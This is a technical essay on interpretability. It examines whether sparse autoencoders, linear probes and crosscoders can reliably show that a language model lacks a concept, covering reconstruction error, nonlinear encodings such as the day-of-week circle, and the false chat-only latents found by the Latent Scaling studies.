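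One model of dictionary scaling assumes that a feature's frequency falls with its rank i as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger would cover only about 25 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered 3 million features.

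Most of the evidence from Michaud and colleagues suggests that this doesn't happen in real SAEs, and they don't claim that it does. When they trained SAEs on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, with every point at the same strength, β was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the strength varied, as it does in at least some real curved features, the SAEs gained almost nothing beyond two latents per dimension, or about four for a circle. The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument against widespread tiling.

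They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries, where it should give many latents nearly identical directions. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a very close neighbour (cosine similarity above 0.97). In the one dictionary they examined, each of these neighbours was dead, so the SAE was not using the pairs to cover a curve.

Their estimate of α also looks too high. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, latent frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula sets the exponent to −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Since β is positive, it would then exceed α, and new features would keep appearing at a steady rate as dictionaries grew. Latents may not match features one to one, so this is weak evidence, but a researcher with a null result has more reason to worry about splitting and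 absorption than about tiling.

### Do nested dictionaries help?

Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries are designed to prevent absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 1,000 entries and the "short" latent comes later. The first 1,000 entries must reconstruct every activation without the later ones. On the word "short", the later latent therefore cannot supply the "starts with S" direction for that reconstruction, so the "starts with S" latent has to be active.

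The drawback of nested SAEs is that the first 1,000 entries act as a small dictionary, and hedging is worse in small dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found that nested SAEs had less absorption but more hedging. Changing how much each level counted in the loss improved the balance, but neither problem went away completely.

On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, the nested design kept its lead in F1 scores when the researchers varied the features' frequencies, correlations and hierarchy. But Korznikov and colleagues ranked it last on the same benchmark. So a nested dictionary's general latent, if it has one, may be cleaner, but a researcher can't assume that the dictionary will miss fewer concepts.

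### Searching for groups of latents

A researcher can also keep the same dictionary and look for several latents at once. In k-sparse probing, she trains a linear probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. She keeps the k latents with the largest weights and trains a new probe on only those.

This works well when a concept has split into a few large pieces. One Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". When Chanin and colleagues went from one latent to two, the F1 score for the letter L rose by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, which had not split, each added latent raised the score by less than 0.01. They treat a rise of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting.

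That rule can miss a concept that has split into many small pieces. If k of M equal pieces are in the group, F1 is 2k/(M + k). With 20 pieces, the second latent raises F1 from 0.10 to 0.18, so the search continues. With 64 pieces, it raises F1 from 0.031 to 0.061. That gain is just under the threshold, so the search stops with one nearly useless latent. A fixed group size, such as 50, avoids this problem.

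Group searches do little to overcome absorption, because each absorbing latent may cover only one word. This is probably why the later steps for L and N added so little, even though the letter latents still fell short of the probes. Adding hundreds of latents would close more of the gap, but the search would then be close to an ordinary linear probe and need about as many labelled texts. It would also be more likely to fit noise, so the researcher should choose the latents on one set of texts and score them on another.

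### Searching several sizes

Leask and colleagues measured how well the best single latent identified known properties of a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive. They found no simple relationship between accuracy and dictionary size across eight datasets and GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes. So a researcher can't treat the result from her largest dictionary as final.

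But null results from a series of dictionary sizes can be quite strong evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose an assistant concept appears once per 100,000 tokens and has 20 equally common varieties. By the rule from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary should have an even chance of including the general concept at about 100,000 live latents, and each variety at about 2 million. Between those sizes, the general concept is common enough to get a latent, but its varieties mostly are not. If a researcher doubles the size each time, four or five dictionaries will fall in this range, and it would be surprising if none of them had an assistant latent.

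This estimate assumes that the rule drawn from concepts with one-word names also applies to assistants, and that the concept of an assistant doesn't combine with others as the colours and shapes did. Every SAE in the series can also lack a feature for the concept if the training text rarely includes assistants, or if the model represents the concept at another layer.

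## Can a concept lie in reconstruction error or in a nonlinear encoding?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs an activation exactly, and searching its latents cannot reveal what is in the reconstruction error. If every dictionary in a series lacks a latent for a concept, the concept could still be in the error of all of them. The model might also encode the concept in some form other than a direction, which linear probes and SAEs could miss even if reconstruction were perfect. Both happen, but the second explanation is easy to overuse because anyone can raise it against any null result.

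### What a high explained variance leaves out

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE rebuilds activations by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(h − ĥ) / Var(h)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the SAE's approximation, and Var is the variance summed over all dimensions. At 0.99, the error has 1% as much variance as the activations, but it could still contain the concept.

Suppose a concept is active on one token in 100,000, and that on those tokens it supplies 5% of the typical squared length of an activation. Its share of the variance over all tokens is about

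0.05 × 1/100,000 = 0.0000005

or 5 parts in 10 million. An unexplained 1% has room for 20,000 such concepts, assuming that they do not overlap. The ordinary Gemma-2-2B dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues compared with their soft-frozen one had an explained variance of 0.85, which leaves room for 300,000.

A high explained variance can rule out that an SAE has completely missed a common, strong concept, but it gives almost no evidence about rare ones. For example, a concept active at the same strength on half of all tokens would account for more than 1% of the variance, so an SAE with an explained variance of 0.99 can't have missed it completely.

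The error is more useful when measured only where the concept should be active. In the example, an SAE that misses the concept loses about 5% of the squared length on those tokens, which is enough to notice. A researcher could compare the error on passages with an assistant to the error on similar passages without one, as Leask and colleagues did for "make sure". A larger error on the assistant passages would not prove that the SAE misses the concept, since an unusual layout could also cause it.

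The error also affects what the model does. Researchers test this by replacing h with ĥ and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a test in which Gao and colleagues made this substitution in GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

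### What the error consists of

Suppose an activation is h = 3w₁ + 2w₂, where the two directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains only w₁. The error is 2w₂. Projecting h onto w₂ is a linear operation, so a matrix can compute this error from h exactly. Now suppose the dictionary also contains w₂, but its latent only activates above a strength of 1. The error is 0.8w₂ at strength 0.8 and zero at strength 2. No linear function of h can reproduce an error that disappears above a threshold. Features missing from the dictionary thus tend to cause linear error, while the SAE's own mistakes tend to cause nonlinear error.

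Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this difference to divide up the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted linear functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. They report that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. The figures varied between SAEs, from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for its squared length. Linear functions predicted a smaller share of the vector for SAEs with larger dictionaries.

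They then compared dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 latents active per token, and arrived at three parts:

error = absent features + other linear error + nonlinear error

The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, while the linear error fell. The researchers attribute the part that keeps falling to features that smaller dictionaries lack and larger ones learn. The fitted curve levels off before the linear error reaches zero, so some linear error would remain even with an enormous dictionary. The exact level is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested.

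As a check, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates closely matched the true amounts, with correlations of 0.98 for noise in the activations and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction. The method did not behave as expected when they used random directions instead of an SAE's latents. The division is probably a fair guide for activations that resemble an SAE's output, but nobody knows how closely real activations resemble it.

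A concept without a latent probably belongs to the absent features, and a larger dictionary might pick it up. It is less clear whether nonlinear error can contain concepts. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error of a dictionary and another on its nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error explained about 46% of the variance, compared with about 41% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 points higher for interpretability. They conclude that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but the gap is small, so it may still contain some.

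When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to ĥ, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear one.

They also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. But the total error on a token doesn't show which concepts are in it, so a larger dictionary may still find concepts that a smaller one missed. In the experiments by Templeton and colleagues, larger dictionaries did add features for rare chemical elements, and by the calculation above, learning one of these barely changes the total error.

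### Training a dictionary on one subject

One way to recover rare concepts is to train the SAE on text where they are common. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text, mostly exam questions, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance. They had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. The general-purpose latents that the paper lists as clinically relevant include ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

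The earlier advice to train on many transcripts of assistants relies on the same effect. If assistants appear on one token in 100,000 of web text but on half the tokens of the transcripts, the share of variance due to the concept in the earlier example rises from 5 parts in 10 million to over 1%. The transcripts must also contain other speakers, because if an assistant were speaking on every token, the concept would add the same vector to every activation, and the SAE could store that vector in its constant term without giving it a latent.

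The medical SAEs had smaller but more nonlinear errors. O'Neill and colleagues define the nonlinear part as a share of the whole activation's variance, so its increase isn't just a result of the total error shrinking. Focused training therefore seems to help with absent features but not with whatever causes nonlinear error. A disease that appears twice in 50 million tokens has almost no effect on any of these measures, so they don't establish the paper's further conclusion that medical SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features the subject requires.

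### Searching the error directly

A researcher with labelled texts can look for a concept in the reconstruction error. She computes e = h − ĥ for each text and trains separate linear probes on h, ĥ and e. If the probe on ĥ succeeds, the SAE has kept the information, even if no single latent represents it. If that probe fails while the other two succeed, the SAE has probably dropped the concept.

A probe's success on the reconstruction error e alone is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the concept. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so a latent that works well may still leave a tenth of its feature in the error. A probe can detect that weak signal as easily as a strong one if the noise is proportionally weaker.

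She should therefore also measure how much of the concept is in the error. Let u be the direction from the average activation for passages without an assistant to the average for passages with one. Since each activation h is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and the error e, the gap between the averages along u splits exactly into a part from ĥ and a part from e. If the gap is 2.0 and ĥ accounts for 1.8 of it, only 10% is in the error and the SAE has captured most of the concept. If ĥ accounts for only 0.1, the SAE has missed nearly all of it.

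A linear probe on e is not a linear probe on h, because the SAE that produced e is nonlinear. If the probe on e succeeds and the one on h fails, the SAE may have done part of the decoding. The comparison also needs labels. Without them, she can train a second SAE on the error, as Engels and colleagues did. (Crosscoders, dictionaries that researchers train on two models at once, can likewise leave information about a base model in their error.)

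### What the encoder assumes

An SAE's encoder computes each latent from one dot product with the activation and one cut-off. This works if each concept adds its own direction to the activation with a non-negative strength, and if few concepts are active at once. A single dot product must also be enough to show whether a concept is active, regardless of which other concepts are active.

That last requirement can fail when directions overlap. Engels and colleagues tested how much error this causes by replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that picks latents one at a time and recalculates what is left to explain after each choice. With the same dictionary and number of active latents, this procedure reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a better encoder would recover little of what these SAEs miss.

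The other requirements concern the model. If the model doesn't store a concept as a direction with a strength, the dictionary has no suitable entry for any encoder to select.

### Seven days on a circle

Days of the week are the standard example of a concept that takes up more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days around a circle in calendar order. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday day 6, day k has roughly the coordinates

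(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in some plane within the activation space.

Whether a linear probe succeeds in this plane depends on what it is trained to detect. A probe for Monday succeeds because, along Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.62 and the other days score below zero, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A probe for the weekend also succeeds, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other. A probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" can get at most five of the seven days right, because a straight line can only separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest. A probe that predicts the day's number explains only 66% of its variation, even though the position on the circle determines the day. The fit is poor because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the numbers furthest apart.

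A linear probe for whether a passage mentions any day could fail completely. Suppose passages that mention no day lie at the centre of the circle. If all seven days are equally common, the passages that mention a day also average to the centre. The two classes then have the same mean, so ordinary training leaves the probe with weights of zero and an accuracy of 50%. Linear black-and-white probes on Othello-GPT failed for the same reason.

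This problem probably doesn't arise in real models. Engels and colleagues found another direction that tracks the feature's intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a flat circle. A linear probe could read "some day of the week" from that direction.

As described earlier, an SAE could tile the circle with one latent for each small arc. A researcher would then find latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and perhaps none for days in general. She would not learn that the days form a circle unless she compared the latents' directions.

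Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. They also scored each shape by how hard it is to break down into simpler features. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

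The circle also affects Mistral 7B's answers. When Engels and colleagues moved an activation early in the model to another day's point on the circle, the model's answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday changed nearly as much as when they replaced the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of 49 such questions right, and guessing would get about 7. Finding the circle in a model therefore doesn't show that the model can use it to answer these questions.

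*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) concludes that the three base models it studied represent the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. When the researchers moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. Expressions of doubt, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre rather than around to the next day. If the conclusion is right, an SAE with seven latents, one for each day, describes these models rather well.

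Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" shifts a day's activation slightly towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. "Very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. A researcher who looked for time of day only on the circle would therefore have missed the model's linear direction for it.

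Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses. The result also might not extend to continuous concepts such as colour, because days are discrete.

### Storing items by size

A network that has to store two digits in a single number could store 7 and 3 as 7.3. To read the second digit, one rounds 7.3 down to 7, subtracts that 7 from 7.3 and multiplies the remainder by ten. The number stores both digits exactly, but they share one direction and differ only in scale.

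Suppose a model stores two random digits as a single number along one direction, so that 7 and 3 become 7.3. A linear probe on this number explains 99% of the variation in the first digit and 1% of the variation in the second. An SAE can reconstruct 7.3 perfectly with one latent of strength 7.3, which a researcher would probably label "first digit". The explained variance is then 1, which leaves no error to search, but the dictionary has no entry for the second digit. An SAE that discarded the second digit would still have an explained variance of 0.99.

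*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code of this kind in small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep everything they need in a single vector, the state. The researchers trained networks to memorise up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. In the smallest networks, each symbol has its own direction, whatever its position in the sequence, and the position determines the scale. The researchers call this an "onion" because one can recover the sequence by peeling off one layer of scale after another.

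They tested each possible code by using it to edit the state. For the onion code, they changed symbol A to symbol B at position j with

new state = old state + sⱼ(E_B − E_A)

where E_A and E_B are learned vectors for the symbols and sⱼ is the scale for that position. For a linear code, they gave each position its own set of directions and swapped the contents between two sequences. If the code is right, the network should then repeat the edited sequence. The table gives the share of sequences for which it did.

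| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without edits | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear code for single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear code for neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both linear codes failed in the two smallest networks. To check whether the method was at fault, Csordás and colleagues applied it to equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input while repeating the sequence. It worked there, so it could find a linear code in a network of this size. The null result was well supported by the standards of this field and probably correct about linear codes, but the information was still in the state.

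The researchers had good reason to keep looking, because a network that repeats 95% of sequences must be storing the symbols somehow. They found out how by inspecting its gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, which would give each position a smaller scale than the one before.

This experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks encode everything linearly, but it used tiny networks with a different design from today's language models. Networks with more dimensions used linear codes. A language model has thousands of dimensions but also has far more than nine symbols to store, so we can't tell from this experiment how often language models use nonlinear codes.

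### A decoder that can find anything

A sufficiently flexible decoder could read the onion code without knowing its form in advance, but it can also learn the answer by itself from the labels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring edits to the decoded concept to change the model's output isn't enough to prevent this.

One of their tests uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They propose an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and ask whether a model implements it. To test this, they train an invertible function that rearranges the activation so that one part stands for the variable. They replace that part with the same part of another sentence's activation, reverse the function and let the model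 continue. The score is how often the model then gives the name the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the function can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect one exists for practically any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activation at each layer. The function can then work as an enormous look-up table, with each activation as a key.

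The experiments went further than the theorem, because the method also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. With a nonlinear function, language models with random weights reached a perfect score, so by this standard an untrained model has the variable for the order of the names. With a linear function, a 410-million-parameter model's score came close to perfect only at the end of training, and until then it roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

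When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, the nonlinear function scored poorly, which suggests it had memorised combinations of names. A nonlinear decoder would be much better evidence if it worked on unfamiliar names and failed on an untrained model.

A flexible function can also fail when the information is there. In a smaller network, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that keeps a copy of its first input, and every function they tried scored about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network encoded the input but that their nonlinear function was too small to use it. The same family of decoders can therefore miss a variable that a trained network encodes, even though it can find one in an untrained model.

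### How much the possibility should count

When a search for a linear assistant concept fails, a critic can reply that the model may encode the concept nonlinearly. If the critic allows any decoder, that claim is almost certainly true of every base model, and of models with random weights too. No null result could then refute the claim, and it gives no reason to think that this base model in particular has the concept.

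The reply that a concept may be encoded nonlinearly becomes testable when the critic proposes a specific code. Such codes can be simple. The circular code for days of the week needs two coordinates, and the "onion" code for sequences needs one scale for each position. If a similarly simple code represents the concept of an assistant, a decoder built on it should work on conversations with new names and layouts and fail on an untrained model. Editing the activation according to the code should also change how the base model continues the conversation.

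There is also good evidence that linear codes are common. Linear probes can recover the board state in Othello-GPT and the first letters of words, and they can find the plane in which the days of the week lie. In their study of SAE error, Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of an activation almost perfectly with a linear function, as expected if activations are sums of many features that each have a direction. These results don't rule out exceptions, which researchers who mostly use linear tools would tend to miss.

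A researcher can account for concepts that linear methods miss by lowering her detection rate. Suppose she believes that 10% of the concepts that models have cannot be found by any linear method, and that her search would find all the others. Her detection rate is then 0.9, and with a false-find rate of 0.05, a null result lowers her probability that the model has the concept from 0.70 to 0.20. If she believes that linear methods miss 50% of concepts, the null result lowers it only to 0.55. A critic who thinks that the null result shows almost nothing must believe that linear methods miss a high share of concepts, and should give reasons for that belief.

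A model's behaviour can be a reason to suspect a nonlinear encoding, as it was for the networks that repeated sequences without a linear code. For an assistant concept, the comparable evidence would be that a base model keeps track of the roles in unfamiliar conversations, as in the test suggested earlier, but well-designed linear searches still don't find the concept.

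## Were features found only in chat models really missing from their base models?

To show that post-training created a concept, a researcher has to find it in the chat model and fail to find it in the base model. If she trains a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model, the two dictionaries will differ in many latents because of their random seeds alone. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Researchers have used crosscoders to list latents that seem to exist only in the chat model, each of which is a null result for the base model. Later work checked thousands of these null results and found that, with the original type of crosscoder, most were probably wrong.

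### One dictionary, two sets of directions

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer for the same token. Its encoder combines them into a single strength zᵢ for each latent. Its decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths but with different directions, bᵢ for the base model and cᵢ for the chat model:

ĥ_base = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + constant

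ĥ_chat = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + constant

The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a penalty on activity:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ [z₁(‖b₁‖ + ‖c₁‖) + z₂(‖b₂‖ + ‖c₂‖) + …]

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's chat and base directions, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, removing the base direction reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, removing the base direction would reduce it only from 1.005 to 1.

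Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each latent had one direction for each model, and the relative lengths of these directions divided the latents into three clear groups. Most latents had directions of about equal length in both models, but each model also had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own. Lindsey and colleagues took these to be features gained or lost during post-training. They called the results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

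The measure behind these groups is the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖b‖, ‖c‖)]

Δ is 0 if a latent's chat direction has no length, 0.5 if its chat and base directions are equally long, and 1 if its base direction has no length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. At 0.9, the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction, so even a chat-only latent may contribute a little to the base model's reconstruction.

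### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the crosscoder can give a latent no base direction although the base model has the concept. In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a useful base direction. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, at strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. As in an ordinary SAE, including a contribution of strength λ/2 or less would add more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error. The loss is therefore lowest when the base reconstruction omits the concept, leaving the whole 0.3 as reconstruction error. On the chat side, the penalty only lowers the contribution from 1 to 0.7. The latent therefore has Δ = 1, the same value as for a concept that the base model lacks.

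In the second, latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent the concept at strength 1 along the same direction. The concept is active in both models on 400 tokens, only in the chat model on 100, and only in the base model on another 100. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. Their total penalty, leaving out λ, is 400 × 2 + 100 + 100 = 1,000.

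The crosscoder can also use two latents, one for all 500 tokens in the chat model and one for all 500 in the base model. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is again 1,000, so the loss does not favour the accurate dictionary. The second solution also uses one fewer dictionary entry, and it produces a latent with Δ = 1 even though the base model has the concept on 80% of the tokens where that latent is active.

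A BatchTopK crosscoder should reduce both problems. It only limits how many latents are active, so it has no penalty that would shrink a useful base direction. In the decoupling example, the accurate three-latent dictionary activates one latent on each of the 600 tokens, for a total of 600 activations, while the two-latent dictionary needs 1,000. The accurate dictionary therefore leaves more activations available for other latents.

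### Testing a latent against the base model's activations

To detect these problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take the latent's chat direction and find the multiple β_base of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations, which means minimising

‖h_base − β_base z c‖²

summed over many tokens. They find β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and compare the two:

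ν = β_base / β_chat

In a simplified case, β is the concept's strength in the model multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens where the concept is present. In the decoupling example, β_base is 0.8 and β_chat is 1, so their ratio, ν, is 0.8. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests that the base model has it to the same degree.

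To identify the cause, they calculate two further ratios. The error ratio uses what is left of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents, so it shows whether the crosscoder failed to rebuild the concept in the base model. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructions ĥ_base and ĥ_chat, so it shows whether other latents have rebuilt it. For the examples above, ignoring the small effect of the penalty on decoupled latents, the results are:

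| Case | Δ | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the concept | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cut-offs are above zero because directions overlap in superposition, so even a new latent can fit the base activations slightly. But they also allow some shared concepts to be classified as chat-specific. For example, a decoupled latent would still pass if the base model had the concept on 40% of the latent's active tokens.

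### How many chat-only latents failed?

In their main test, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. They trained one crosscoder with the original L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, both on a mixture of web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134.

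Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 (67%) had an error or reconstruction ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues counted as a false attribution to the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, one of 134 did. They do not report how many latents exceeded the cut-off on each ratio, but the L1 latents' error ratios only went up to about 0.5, so the latents above 0.6 must mainly have had high reconstruction ratios. Decoupling was probably the more common cause, though shrinkage may have affected many of the same latents.

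The L1 crosscoder still classified most latents correctly. It had 53,569 shared latents, so if the 2,132 false chat-only latents were its only misses, it correctly classified about 96% of the latents that the base model also had. But only about 2% of the latents were new, so the misses outnumbered the new ones by two to one. In the earlier rule for null results, these figures correspond to a prior of 0.98 and a detection rate of 0.96. The calculation is rough because it leaves out latents with intermediate values of Δ and assumes that Latent Scaling was always right. The prior would be lower for a concept closely tied to being an assistant, because post-training is more likely to have added it.

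Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two pairs of Llama models and on two models with more specialised training. In the last two rows of the table, the starting model had already gone through post-training.

| Comparison | L1 latents found only after training | False | BatchTopK latents found only after training | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
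| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The L1 result is consistent across the five pairs. An L1 crosscoder that another group trained on the same Gemma models also showed signs of both problems. The evidence for BatchTopK is less consistent, since about one in eight of its chat-only latents for the Llama models was false.

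A low Δ doesn't reliably mean a concept is shared, either. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 in the chat-only range. So at least 167 latents looked specific to the chat model under Latent Scaling, even though their base directions were more than a fifth as long as their chat directions.

### The latents that passed

Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret, and they make quite fine distinctions. Latent 70149 is strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) and inactive on "Why are men so evil?". Latent 20384, which responds to stereotypes, is inactive on the first question and active on the second (53.5). Another latent responds to questions that need current information, such as today's gold price, but not to a question about what determines the price. The table lists some of these latents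 with their reconstruction ratios and the share of their activity that falls on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

| Latent | What it responds to | Reconstruction ratio | Activity on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38009 | The model has just refused a request | 0.06 | 97% |
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 0.22 | 27% |
| 6583 | Questions the model lacks the information to answer | 0.25 | 39% |
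| 14350 | False statements by the user | 0.33 | 16% |
| 2138 | Personal questions, especially about the model itself | 0.43 | 28% |

All five latents have error ratios close to zero, but their reconstruction ratios differ a lot. There is good evidence that the base model lacks the latent that follows a refusal, and much weaker evidence that it lacks latent 2138, which responds to personal questions. Latent 2138 reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it is one of the closest in the list to a concept of the assistant as someone to talk to. But by the measure above, its chat direction fits the base model's reconstruction 43% as well as it fits the chat model's. Only three of the 134 latents had a higher reconstruction ratio.

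Some of the latents also affect what the chat model does. When Minder and colleagues added latent 70149 to the activations on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model at first refused to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Adding latent 20384 at five times its maximum strength made the model warn about stereotypes. In both cases the model then explained how to make cheese. These are single examples, but the two latents produced different refusals that fit what normally activates them.

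In a larger test on 512 conversations, Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's usual ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. Near the start of a response, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%.

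In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by the two Latent Scaling ratios identified the important ones, while ranking them by Δ did not. This is good evidence that the ratios measure something real, because they were calculated without using the model's output. The test doesn't show how much the 134 chat-only latents contribute alone, since the top half also contains more than 1,400 others. The dictionary also captures only part of the difference between the models. Using every latent reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of the response but by only 59% over full responses, where the chat model's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference as the latents did.

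### What "chat-specific" leaves open

A latent can be chat-specific because the base model lacks the concept or because the base model has it but uses it on other texts. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish these cases. Latent Scaling tests for the chat direction only on tokens where the latent is active, so the ratio would be near zero even if the base model used the same direction, but only on other texts.

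Some concepts that seem to be found only in the chat model may also be in the base model. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and some pairs were almost never strongly active together. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models seem to encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently. The base model has these concepts in the sense that it can represent them, even if they aren't active on the same inputs as in the chat model.

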